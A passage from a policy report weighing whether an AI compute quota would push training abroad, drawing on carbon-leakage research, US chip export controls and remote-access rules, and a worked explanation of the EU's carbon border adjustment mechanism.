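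For the second route, the researchers compared the cost of carbon with other costs. German data centres spent about €2 billion on electricity in 2022, of which about €220 million came from the rise in the EU's carbon price between 2018 and 2021. At average American industrial electricity prices, the whole bill would have been about €0.75 billion. Companies could thus have saved nearly six times the added carbon cost by moving to the United States, yet the data centres stayed in Germany. Electricity makes up at most a third of the total cost of owning a data centre, so the rise in the carbon price added at most about 4% to that total. Energy was only about 6% of the cost of developing GPT-4 and about 4% for Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

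Schmid and colleagues conclude that significant carbon leakage from AI is currently unlikely. Operators can pass higher costs on to their customers, and the largest companies have made climate commitments. Data-protection law keeps some work in Europe. AI companies are also growing so fast that they care more about expanding quickly than saving money. One interviewee recalled that even the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023 had not caused major moves out of Europe among companies that rent space in shared data centres. These reasons are plausible, but they rest on economic theory and expert judgement rather than observed decisions about where to build.

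The conclusion does not apply to a quota. A company that values speed above cost will accept a 4% increase in its expenses, but a limit on training slows it down.

### What holds training in place

Limited access to chips has been the most effective barrier so far. The American think tank CNAS (2026), which also published Egan's report, describes chip production as a binding constraint on new computing capacity. A country with cheap power and empty buildings must still compete for chips, and it usually needs American permission to buy them. When US officials returned Alibaba's and ByteDance's applications for 1.12 million H200s, they stopped an expansion about as large as all the computing capacity China was then renting abroad. After the rule of November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

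Access to electricity determines where companies build new data centres, but it does not always favour the United States. A long wait for a grid connection can matter more than the price of electricity, and Schmid and colleagues cite a forecast that developers may pay a large premium to start sooner. A separate Carnegie Endowment report finds that American data centre projects move faster than those in most other countries. But limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are making it harder to build in the United States, while the Gulf states are using their energy and capital to attract developers. A quota would give companies one more reason to build in the Gulf.

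A non-member would also have to build on an enormous scale. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a site that matches today's largest will have less than a third of the record capacity a year later. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But if a quota stopped members from building ever larger sites for training, the record would grow more slowly and be easier for outsiders to match.

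Money is scarcer than the companies' size might suggest. Epoch AI expected capital spending at the five largest American cloud companies to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they will have to borrow more or draw on their savings. Lenders dislike legal risk, which can appear quickly. YTL Power, a Malaysian company with a data-centre business, lost an eighth of its market value in one week of November 2026, when investors began to worry about its dealings with Megaspeed, a cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China. A data centre that depended on companies avoiding a quota could also have trouble raising money, since its business would collapse if its government later joined the regime.

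Developers must also trust the country that hosts their weights. Chinese companies could legally have rented chips inside the United States, but the Carnegie Endowment thinks they mostly chose third countries because Washington has more power to collect intelligence within its own borders. For the same reason, an American licensee might hesitate to put its best model in a country with close ties to China. In mid-2025, the security measures for the Gulf projects were still under discussion. Data laws may also prevent developers from moving some training data abroad. ChinaTalk considers Chinese law on exporting user data a significant barrier to training abroad, and Schmid and colleagues count nearly 100 measures in 40 countries that restrict where companies may store or send data.

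Where staff live limits where a company can train AI less than one might expect, since they can work on a foreign cluster remotely. A director of the Chinese data-centre company GDS told Asia Times that American export controls restrict shipments of chips but not the movement of AI data. ByteDance has large AI teams outside China, in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle.

These barriers slow building much more than renting. Chinese companies needed only a contract and a network connection to rent chips that someone else had already installed, and the move took months. A licensee that wanted more capacity than non-members had available to rent would need land, power, permits, loans and new chips, which would probably take several years. In the short term, a quota might therefore move only a few very large training runs to non-members.

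### After California's and the EU's laws

AI companies have warned several times that regulation would make them or their staff leave. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote that SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so the prediction went untested. A year later California adopted a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco after it was adopted.

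The EU has had a similar experience. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said that it had no plans to leave. In 2024 Meta decided not to release its new multimodal models (which process images as well as text) in the EU, because it found European regulation too unpredictable. In July 2025, shortly before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, Meta refused to sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice. Meta's decisions went further than a threat, but they concerned a product launch and a code, not where it trains its models. There is no well-known case of a developer moving frontier training abroad because of either law.

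The absence of such cases is only modest evidence that training would not move abroad under a quota. Neither law limits how much a developer may train, and compliance is cheap for companies of this size. Schmid and colleagues cite an estimate that the AI Act would cost the world industry €1.6–3.3 billion in 2025, while the largest American technology companies expected to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. California and Europe also had little frontier training to drive out. Many of the largest American data centres are in states with cheaper land and power than California, and Europe had few of comparable size.

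The AI Act applies to AI systems put into service in the EU wherever the developer trained them. Schmid and colleagues therefore expect it to cause no geographic shift. A quota that counted only training on members' territory would lack this safeguard.

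## How far chip export controls limit training outside

Only a few companies in a few countries make the tools, memory and processors that advanced AI needs. If those countries belonged to a compute quota regime, they could limit the supply of chips to everyone else as well as their own training. They might therefore be in a stronger position than countries with climate policies, which mostly restrict demand for fuel. A country with a carbon price can make its own factories burn less coal, but it usually can't control how much coal other countries dig up or who buys it. The United States already controls exports of AI chips, mainly to slow AI development in China. Its experience is the best available guide to how well such limits work, although no country has combined them with a quota at home.

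### Restricting supply and demand together

A quota on its own reduces licensees' demand for chips, so the price falls and outsiders buy more. Restricting supply raises the price and leads outsiders to buy less, but it also gives any chipmakers outside the regime a reason to produce more. A regime that uses both can leave the price roughly unchanged.

In the invented market of 10 million chips, a quota cut licensees' purchases by 1 million, the price fell by about 6%, and non-members bought 120,000 more. If members also made their chipmakers offer 500,000 fewer chips at any given price, the price would fall by only 3%, and non-members would buy about 60,000 more. With a supply cut of 1 million, the price would not change, and non-members would have no reason to buy more.

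Cutting supply causes its own kind of leakage, because production can also move abroad. Suppose members' chipmakers cut their output and may not raise it again when the price goes up. Outsiders make a share σ of the world's chips, their output has an elasticity of f, and world demand has an elasticity of d. For small changes, outsiders replace a fraction

σf ÷ (d + σf)

of the cut. If d and f are both 1 and outsiders produce half the world's supply, as they easily might with coal, they replace a third of it. If they produce 4%, they replace slightly less than 4%. The second figure is closer to the position in AI chips, where Huawei, China's main producer, makes about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

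In *Buy Coal!* (2012), Bård Harstad worked out this logic for fossil fuels. He showed that a climate coalition could prevent leakage by buying foreign coal deposits and leaving them in the ground. It would buy the deposits that are barely worth mining, because their owners start digging when the price rises. Once the coalition holds them, outsiders' output no longer responds to small changes in price. Members of a chip regime cannot buy Chinese factories that don't exist yet, but they could achieve a similar effect by refusing to sell the tools those factories would need.

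Samuel Kortum and David Weisbach, in *Optimal Unilateral Carbon Policy*, asked what a coalition of countries should do if the rest of the world has no carbon policy. The best policy they find taxes both the extraction of fuel and its use. The balance between the two taxes depends on how strongly foreign producers and foreign buyers respond to the price. If foreign producers respond weakly and foreign buyers strongly, the coalition should rely more on restricting supply. Both conditions probably hold for AI chips, at least for a few years.

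Unlike a cut in production, an export control limits who may buy chips. If non-members had a fixed allowance of chips, a lower price would not let them buy more, so leakage through the chip price would be zero as long as nobody evaded the limit. Other users inside the regime would buy the chips that licensees gave up, or factories would make fewer. However, the quota would make chips cheaper inside the regime while the controls kept them scarce outside. The wider this price gap, the more smugglers can earn and the more a new chipmaker outside can charge.

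### Who makes the chips

Nvidia and other American companies design most AI chips. A manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, prints the design on silicon with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Other machines deposit and etch the layers of the chip. The finished processor then needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

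Each of these steps is necessary, so in principle a member that controls one of them can stop outsiders from making more advanced chips. If a supplier country stayed out of the regime, it would matter sooner for some steps than for others. The last column of the table is a rough judgement.

| Step | Main suppliers | Countries | What outsiders could do if these countries did not join |
|---|---|---|---|
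| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Build new chip factories over several years |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | The same |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Finish more AI chips of their own within months |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | Taiwan | Order chips to their own designs |
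| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States | Buy finished chips at once |

The regime would therefore need the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. American membership matters most because, without it, the largest developers would be outside the regime and the other four countries would have to withhold tools, memory or manufacturing from an ally with great power to retaliate. Malaysia and the Gulf states are less important to supply because they host data centres but provide none of these inputs. China is the only likely non-member with a substantial AI chip industry.

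American law applies to some of the other suppliers without their governments' consent. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Rhodium Group describes a December 2024 provision that extends this authority to chipmaking tools from any country if they contain a single American chip. These powers work much better when allies cooperate. In early 2025, Japan and the Netherlands restricted spare parts and upgrades for Chinese factories, but their engineers could keep servicing machines already there. American toolmakers had to withdraw their service staff from advanced production lines as early as 2022.

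### A quota for whole countries

The nearest precedent for a chip export limit on every non-member is the US diffusion rule of January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, issued it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. As Rhodium Group explains, the rule divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy chips freely, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none. All other countries formed a middle tier, and by default each could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027.

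The effect of this allowance on training is easy to work out. The speed assumed earlier for an H100 is about 40% of its peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If a country put all 50,000 chips into a single run of 90 days, the total would be

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold the same rule used to define the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. With 50,000 H100s, a run of that size would take about 290 days. Estimates for the largest runs of 2026 are less certain because leading developers rarely disclose their training compute. If these runs had grown threefold a year since Grok 4's release, they would have passed 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, more than ten times what the country could do in 90 days. An allowance of this size limits frontier training but does not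 rule it out, because the country could slowly match last year's best models if a single developer used all its chips.

Countries could also import more chips than the default allowance. According to the White House's summary of the rule, orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips would not count towards the allowance, and a government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double it. A company that met American security standards could apply to buy the equivalent of 320,000 chips over two years. That many H100s could do about 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days.

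Country quotas are also weaker if companies can rent chips across borders. A developer that rented the full allowance of ten countries and could train across distant sites would have enough chips for a run of 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, even though no country had exceeded its limit. A regime would therefore need to count chips by user as well as by country.

The diffusion rule's practical effect is unknown, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Rhodium Group had criticised the caps as defying market logic in some cases and warned that they might soon be obsolete. The rule also split the EU's internal market by placing some member states in the top tier and others in the middle one.

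### American controls in December 2026

The controls in force are narrower and target China rather than non-members in general. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case decisions on sales of somewhat older chips to China. The policy covers chips below a limit on memory bandwidth and a limit on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The TPP limit is 21,000. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, and its H200, which is about as fast but has better memory, also qualifies. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a licence requires, among other conditions, proof of sufficient supply in the United States, third-party testing there, and checks on customers and remote access.

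Under this policy, the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to official data cited in Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*. By number of chips, that is 18 times what the diffusion rule would have allowed a typical middle-tier country in three years. However, the approved chips were not necessarily delivered. By December, Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

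A second rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers rented chips. BIS (2026) said that it would prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. The limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres, and still applies if a data centre's owner changes its use or customers after buying the chips.

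ChinaTalk equates this threshold to about 760 H100s. In 90 days, that many chips could perform roughly 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far less than a frontier training run uses. To perform 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time, a Chinese company would need about 32,000 H100s, or more than 40 sites just under the threshold. If the company linked those sites for a single training run, the rule would apply to their combined capacity.

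The rule also requires data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies to get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports an exemption for work such as social media, if the operator can show that the data centre does only commercial work with no risk to national security. Whether a data centre meets that condition could be hard to judge, since Alibaba and ByteDance build advanced models alongside their commercial businesses.

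Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the end user is, unless the buyer is American. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies. The exemption for American buyers suits a policy against China but not a compute quota. An American licensee could use the exemption to build a large cluster in Malaysia. If the quota covered only training on members' territory, neither the quota nor the export controls would stop the licensee from training there.

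The legal basis for controlling rented chips is uncertain. BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over rented chips, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS now claims that an October 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly doubts. A quota regime would do better to write this power into its founding law.

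### Pending bills and allied participation

Congress may soon tighten chip export controls. Eastland reports that party leaders and committee chairs have agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. None of the three had become law by early December. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions against remote access. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some means of tracking their location or checking inventories. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking tools.

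Location checks would matter a great deal to a quota regime, because without them it could count the chips leaving a member country but not trace where they ended up. Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and perhaps infeasible. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install its own software, which can show American auditors where chips are. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) criticises a March draft of the bill for allowing periodic inspections, which a dishonest operator could prepare for, and for giving the Commerce Department a year to require tracking. Rehman has no legal training, but random or short-notice visits would clearly be better than periodic ones.

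Allied governments do not yet cooperate on export controls in the way a quota regime would need. Under the Match Act, the United States would first negotiate with key allies, then apply its controls to their companies even if the allies did not agree. The Dutch company ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the cost to the Netherlands would be considerable. An earlier draft would have banned ASML and its competitors from servicing restricted machines in China, but lawmakers have softened the bill to allow this work with American permission.

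The future of these rules depends partly on enforcement. BIS had only eight export-control officers stationed abroad in 2025, including one for all of Southeast Asia. The total should reach 20 by the end of 2026 and could reach 65 a year later if Congress approves the money. China has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, compares strict enforcement with bargaining over controls, and considers a course between the two more likely than either. A compute quota would be hard to sustain if its members might trade away the chip controls.

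### How much computing the controls miss

Export controls stop new shipments, but their largest gap is the chips that outsiders already have, which can train models for years. IFP's forecast for China, made before the November rule, implies that the country would have 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 even without rented chips. That is 30% more than the 2026 total with rented chips included, compared with a 91% increase in the full forecast. Perfect enforcement of the November rule would therefore slow the growth of Chinese computing without reversing it.

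China would still have enough chips for very large training runs without the ones it rents. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that it has about 2.4 million other H100-equivalents suitable for frontier training. If one developer had a tenth of these in suitable clusters and ran them as efficiently as H100s, it could do about 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, more than Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. In practice, the chips are spread across many companies, which also use them to serve customers.

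Losing rented chips may still slow individual developers. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a source familiar with Moonshot's operations who said the time between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing. Another source said the new rule could delay Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, from November into 2027. Delays on this scale would matter to a quota regime because outsiders would take longer to catch up with members. But both sources are anonymous and described only possible delays.

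Smuggled chips matter nearly as much as rented ones. IFP estimates that they provide about 22% of China's AI computing in 2026, or roughly 1 million H100-equivalents. This is above Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 for the end of 2025 but within its range. In the largest known prosecution, American authorities charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, equivalent to roughly 80,000 H100s, would have cost about as much. If the $2.5 billion had bought the same chips, even this case would account for less than a tenth of IFP's estimate.

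Stricter rules on renting could increase smuggling. People in the industry told Mint that some small operators with only Chinese customers might earn more by sending their chips to China than by looking for new business. Each chip sent there would undo part of the rules' effect and would be harder to monitor than in a Malaysian data centre.

More efficient algorithms also weaken the controls, by reducing the number of chips that outsiders need. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a developer limited to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP could, after two years, train a model that would have taken eight times as much, or 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, at the start. Outsiders with few chips would find fewer of these improvements themselves, as Anthropic points out, but they could still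 use discoveries that others published.

Rhodium Group gives another reason not to worry: leading developers use the same improvements to build larger models and so keep their lead. A quota would remove much of this advantage, because licensees could adopt the better algorithms but not add compute. They might remain ahead if they had more chips than anyone outside, but the models that outsiders could train would become more capable every year. To keep all models below a certain level, a regime would have to reduce outsiders' access to chips over time, which would mean recovering or disabling chips it had already let them buy.

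### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics of export controls argue that they create the competitor they are meant to hold back, because a Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei money to develop better ones. According to Rhodium Group, US policymakers had stopped disputing this by early 2025 and accepted greater Chinese self-reliance as a consequence of the controls.

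A fairly convincing part of the argument is that American rules have made it much harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad, so they must turn to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which gains customers and practice. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that SMIC had raised the share of usable chips on its AI production line from 20% to 40% in about a year, which would double output from the same amount of silicon. SMIC did this with older lithography machines and a more laborious process because it cannot buy EUV equipment. Huawei has brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027.

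Dutch and Japanese toolmakers say that if they withdrew their engineers from Chinese factories, local engineers who already know the machines would take over the servicing, and China would learn to do without outside help sooner. The toolmakers have an interest in keeping this business, but the risk they describe is real.

None of this shows how quickly Chinese chipmaking would have advanced without the controls. As Anthropic points out, China launched its main industrial programme, Made in China 2025, and a large state investment fund for chips years before the first major controls of October 2022. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who rejected the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. Anthropic has a commercial interest, so its choice of evidence warrants some caution.

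Production figures support its case. An analysis that Anthropic cites puts the total processing performance of Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and Epoch AI also estimates less than 4% for 2026, according to ServerNews. Huawei's output could still grow as its share falls. If Nvidia's output tripled and Huawei's share halved, Huawei would make 50% more. Even so, Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia four years after the controls began.

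The main limit on Chinese chip output is probably a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Epoch AI identifies as the biggest obstacle to expansion. Huawei relied on HBM from South Korea until the United States restricted sales of it to China in December 2024, and press reports had given Huawei about six months' warning to build up a stock. This suggests that banning finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, while banning memory and chipmaking tools makes it harder for them to meet the extra demand. Regime members that banned only finished chips would see the most substitution of Chinese chips for the banned ones.

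Chinese developers also respond to the controls by reducing their need for top chips. Brookings's *China is running multiple AI races* links their interest in other kinds of progress partly to limits on the chips they can buy. Money is another constraint. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, so they would probably need state support to pay for a rapid expansion of domestic chip production.

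Chinese companies were due to rent 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. IFP expected chips of non-American design to provide 3.1 million by then, about 35% of China's total. Even if all of these were Chinese, domestic producers would have to nearly double that number to replace the rented chips. Lin's sources think Huawei might partly fill the gap by 2027 but expect Chinese models to fall further behind in the near term.

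A quota that lasted two or three years could therefore rely on export controls even if they did encourage substitutes. Over ten years the risk is much greater, because SMIC and Chinese memory makers would have time to improve, and high prices outside the regime would reward them for it. Licensed sales of American chips to China also carry a risk. In one of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, China meets part of its demand with American chips and exports its own older chips to poorer countries. If that happened under a quota regime, other non-members could buy chips that members hadn't made and couldn't withhold.

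## How the EU charges carbon at its border

A border adjustment puts a price on what members buy from outsiders, whereas export controls restrict what members can sell to them. The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is by far the largest border adjustment in operation. Importers of certain goods have to buy certificates for the greenhouse gases that factories abroad released while making the goods. The certificate price follows the price of allowances in the EU Emissions Trading System (ETS). From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers only had to report these emissions. They also have to pay for the emissions from goods imported since 1 January 2026, and will start paying in 2027.

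### One shipment of steel

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) covers imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. According to Mondaq's *European Union Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, the exact customs code also matters, so two products with the same steel content can be treated differently.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2083* (2025), which amended the original 2023 law, exempts a company from the charge if its combined imports of steel, aluminium, fertilisers and cement weigh no more than 50 tonnes in a calendar year. A company that goes over the limit owes certificates for all its imports of these goods that year. Mondaq's *Operationalisation And Simplification Of The EU CBAM* relays a claim that 90% of importers will benefit, but the limit should exempt no more than 1% of the emissions because a few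 large importers bring in most of the goods. Authorities can disregard sham arrangements, such as splitting one company's orders among several others to stay under 50 tonnes.

Only an authorised declarant may import more than the limit. The Antwerp company applies to the Belgian authorities for this status. A company with no base in the EU must import through a customs agent, who takes on its obligations. The EU therefore always has someone within its jurisdiction to penalise. The foreign mill has no obligations to the EU, though its customers will press it for data.

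The declarant must then establish how much carbon dioxide the steel embeds. For a product made from other covered materials, the emissions per tonne are

(A + M₁s₁ + M₂s₂ + …) ÷ Q,

where A is what the mill itself emits, Q is its output in tonnes, M₁ and M₂ are the tonnes of each input material, and s₁ and s₂ are the emissions embedded in a tonne of each. If the mill emits 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide while turning 1,000 tonnes of pig iron, which embeds 1.5 tonnes per tonne, into 1,000 tonnes of steel, the result is (500 + 1,500) ÷ 1,000 = 2. For steel and aluminium only direct emissions count. The coal that a power station burns to supply the mill with electricity does not.

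An independent verifier has to check these figures. According to National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), the verifier must generally visit the plant in the first year and at least once every two years after that.

### Default values

A declarant can avoid this by using a default value, which is the average emissions per tonne for that product in the country of origin, plus a mark-up. If the EU has no reliable data for a country, it uses the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions per tonne. McCloskey's *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote* (2025) lists the mark-up in a table for steel importers as 10% for 2026, 20% for 2027 and 30% from 2028.

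During most of the reporting phase, default values were only a fallback. Declarants may now choose freely between them and verified figures, which favours the plants with the highest emissions. If a country's average is 2 tonnes, a mill that emits 3 can withhold its figures and let its customers declare the average plus a mark-up, which comes to 2.2 tonnes in 2026 and 2.6 from 2028. A mill that emits 1 tonne has good reason to pay for a verifier. The mark-up reduces the advantage of withholding figures, but even at its 2028 level it would remove that advantage only for mills less than 30% above the average.

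### Carbon prices paid abroad

The declarant can also deduct a carbon price that the producer has paid in another country. Under the Commission's detailed rules, summarised in SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, the declarant can deduct only what the producer effectively paid, after subtracting free allowances, refunds and other compensation. An independent certifier must confirm the amount, unless the declarant uses a default carbon price published by the Commission. A declarant that uses default emissions may use only the default carbon price.

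Suppose the mill's government charges €15 a tonne, and a CBAM certificate costs €75. The mill pays €30,000 on 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which reduces the number of certificates due by 400. If the government gave the mill free allowances for 90% of its emissions, the mill would pay only €3,000, and the deduction would fall to 40.

Foreign producers can also count some international carbon credits, which finance emission cuts in another country, towards the price they have paid. SteelOrbis reports that credits issued under the Paris Agreement may cover up to 10% of the emissions reported under the foreign scheme. European firms cannot currently use such credits in the EU ETS, according to Mondaq's *International Carbon Credits Under The Proposed EU ETS Revision*, so the rules on credits are more generous to foreign producers.

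### How the charge phases in

Importers do not yet pay for all of their emissions, because European steelmakers still receive most of their allowances free. The EU therefore subtracts an adjustment for free allocation. The implementing act on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, builds it from the quantity of goods, a benchmark, a factor that falls each year, and a correction that the EU also applies to its own free allowances. With the last of these set at 1, the number of certificates due is

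M × (E − f × B) − D,

where M is the tonnes of steel, E the emissions per tonne, f the share of free allocation still in place, B the benchmark and D the deduction for carbon prices paid abroad.

Take an invented benchmark of 1.4 tonnes and assume that the mill has paid no carbon price. In 2026, f is 97.5%, so the liable amount is

2,000 − 0.975 × 1,400 = 635 tonnes,

and at €75 a tonne the charge is €47,625. The steel exceeds the benchmark by 600 tonnes of carbon dioxide in total, and only the other 35 tonnes come from the phase-out of free allocation. An importer whose steel embedded exactly 1.4 tonnes would pay just €2,625. The table shows how the charge on the same shipment grows if the price and the benchmark stay the same.

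| Year | Free allocation still in place | Liable tonnes | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 635 | €47,625 |
| 2027 | 95% | 670 | €50,250 |
| 2028 | 90% | 740 | €55,500 |
| 2029 | 77.5% | 915 | €68,625 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 1,279 | €95,925 |
| 2031 | 39% | 1,454 | €109,050 |
| 2032 | 26.5% | 1,629 | €122,175 |
| 2033 | 14% | 1,804 | €135,300 |
| 2034 | 0% | 2,000 | €150,000 |

Using default values raises the bill by a larger percentage in the early years. With the 10% mark-up, the Antwerp company would declare 2,200 tonnes, still subtract 1,365, and pay €62,625, which is 31% more than without the mark-up. The true figure would differ somewhat because the EU uses separate benchmarks for default declarations.

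Most of the increase comes after 2028, so the charge is small when importers first have to pay it. The later steps could change, because the schedule is part of the ETS directive, which the Commission proposed to revise in July 2026.

Member states will start selling certificates on 1 February 2027. The price for 2026 imports is the average auction price of EU ETS allowances in the quarter of import, and for later imports it will be the weekly average. The Antwerp company has until 30 September 2027 to declare its 2026 imports and surrender certificates for them. From 2027 it must also hold, at the end of each quarter, certificates for at least half of the emissions imported so far that year, after the adjustment for free allocation. For every missing certificate it pays the same penalty as a European firm that fails to surrender an allowance, and it still has to surrender the certificate.

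### The first year

The scheme started without obvious disruption at customs. Between 1 and 7 January 2026, more than 12,000 companies applied for authorisation and over 4,100 had received it, according to SteelOrbis' *CBAM implementation begins smoothly* (2026). Customs systems automatically validated 10,483 import declarations in the same week. Companies that applied by 31 March could continue importing while they waited for a decision. Iron and steel made up 98% of the 1.66 million tonnes that importers declared in the first six days, with Turkey, China and India among the main countries of origin. These are the EU's own figures for the first few days, so they give little indication of how accurately importers will declare their emissions in 2027.

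Calculating the bill was harder, because the default values for all products and countries fill more than 2,400 pages and some entries were missing or wrong. The Commission said a correction in July was needed because the errors made it impossible to calculate the free-allocation adjustment correctly (Europalov, *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme*, 2026). It published ten guidance documents in August, and trade media reported its detailed rules on foreign carbon prices only in November. For most of the year, then, some importers signed contracts without knowing exactly what they would owe.

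The effect on trade is not yet clear. Nobody bought a certificate in 2026, though a careful importer would already have included the expected cost in its prices. If steel sells for €700 a tonne, the €48 a tonne in the example adds about 7%, which could move some orders to cleaner mills. But importers may have stocked up in late 2025 to avoid the charge, which would temporarily reduce imports in early 2026. A fair test needs data from later years, when the charge is higher.

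Political support for the charge weakened in places as soon as it began to cost money. In March 2026, *The CBAM Definitive Phase* (Delsuax, 2026) reported that some policymakers wanted to suspend it for fertilisers to make them cheaper for farmers. In December, EU negotiators agreed on a procedure for temporary exemptions when serious and unforeseen circumstances severely harm the internal market, or when prices in the EU rise over a sustained period. The second condition could weaken the charge considerably, because the charge works by raising the price of carbon-intensive goods.

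### Goods made from steel

A charge on raw steel can push leakage further down the supply chain. A European maker of steel shelving pays for carbon whether it buys its steel at home or abroad, while a foreign competitor can make shelves from uncharged steel and ship them to Europe without buying certificates. Once free allocation ends, the European firm's disadvantage would be up to €150 per tonne of steel in the example. Importers could also avoid the charge by having a supplier cut, bend or weld the steel just enough to change its customs code.

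On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend CBAM to 417 such products from 2028. The Commission had proposed about 180 a year earlier, and Parliament wanted 457 (Silva, 2026, *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause*). The Commission expects the annual value of imports under CBAM to rise from €111 billion to €265 billion. Both institutions still have to adopt the deal formally.

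To qualify, a product must meet three criteria. Carbon-related costs must make up at least 5% of its total cost, imports must supply at least 10% of the EU market, and its production must cause at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. The first criterion excludes most complex goods. If a product is almost all steel and so bears €150 in carbon costs per tonne, it meets the first criterion at a total cost of €2,000 per tonne (7.5%) but not at €5,000 (3%). The 417 products are, on average, almost 80% steel and aluminium.

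This is a reasonable place to stop, since a carbon cost of 3% is less likely than one of 7.5% to drive a manufacturer abroad, and the paperwork would be much worse for a machine with hundreds of parts. But some leakage through finished goods will remain. The deal also closes a smaller gap in online trade. According to SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension*, from July 2028 sellers will have to surrender certificates for distance sales of covered goods of any value, so that they cannot avoid the charge by splitting a large delivery into small parcels.

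### New carbon prices and a trade dispute

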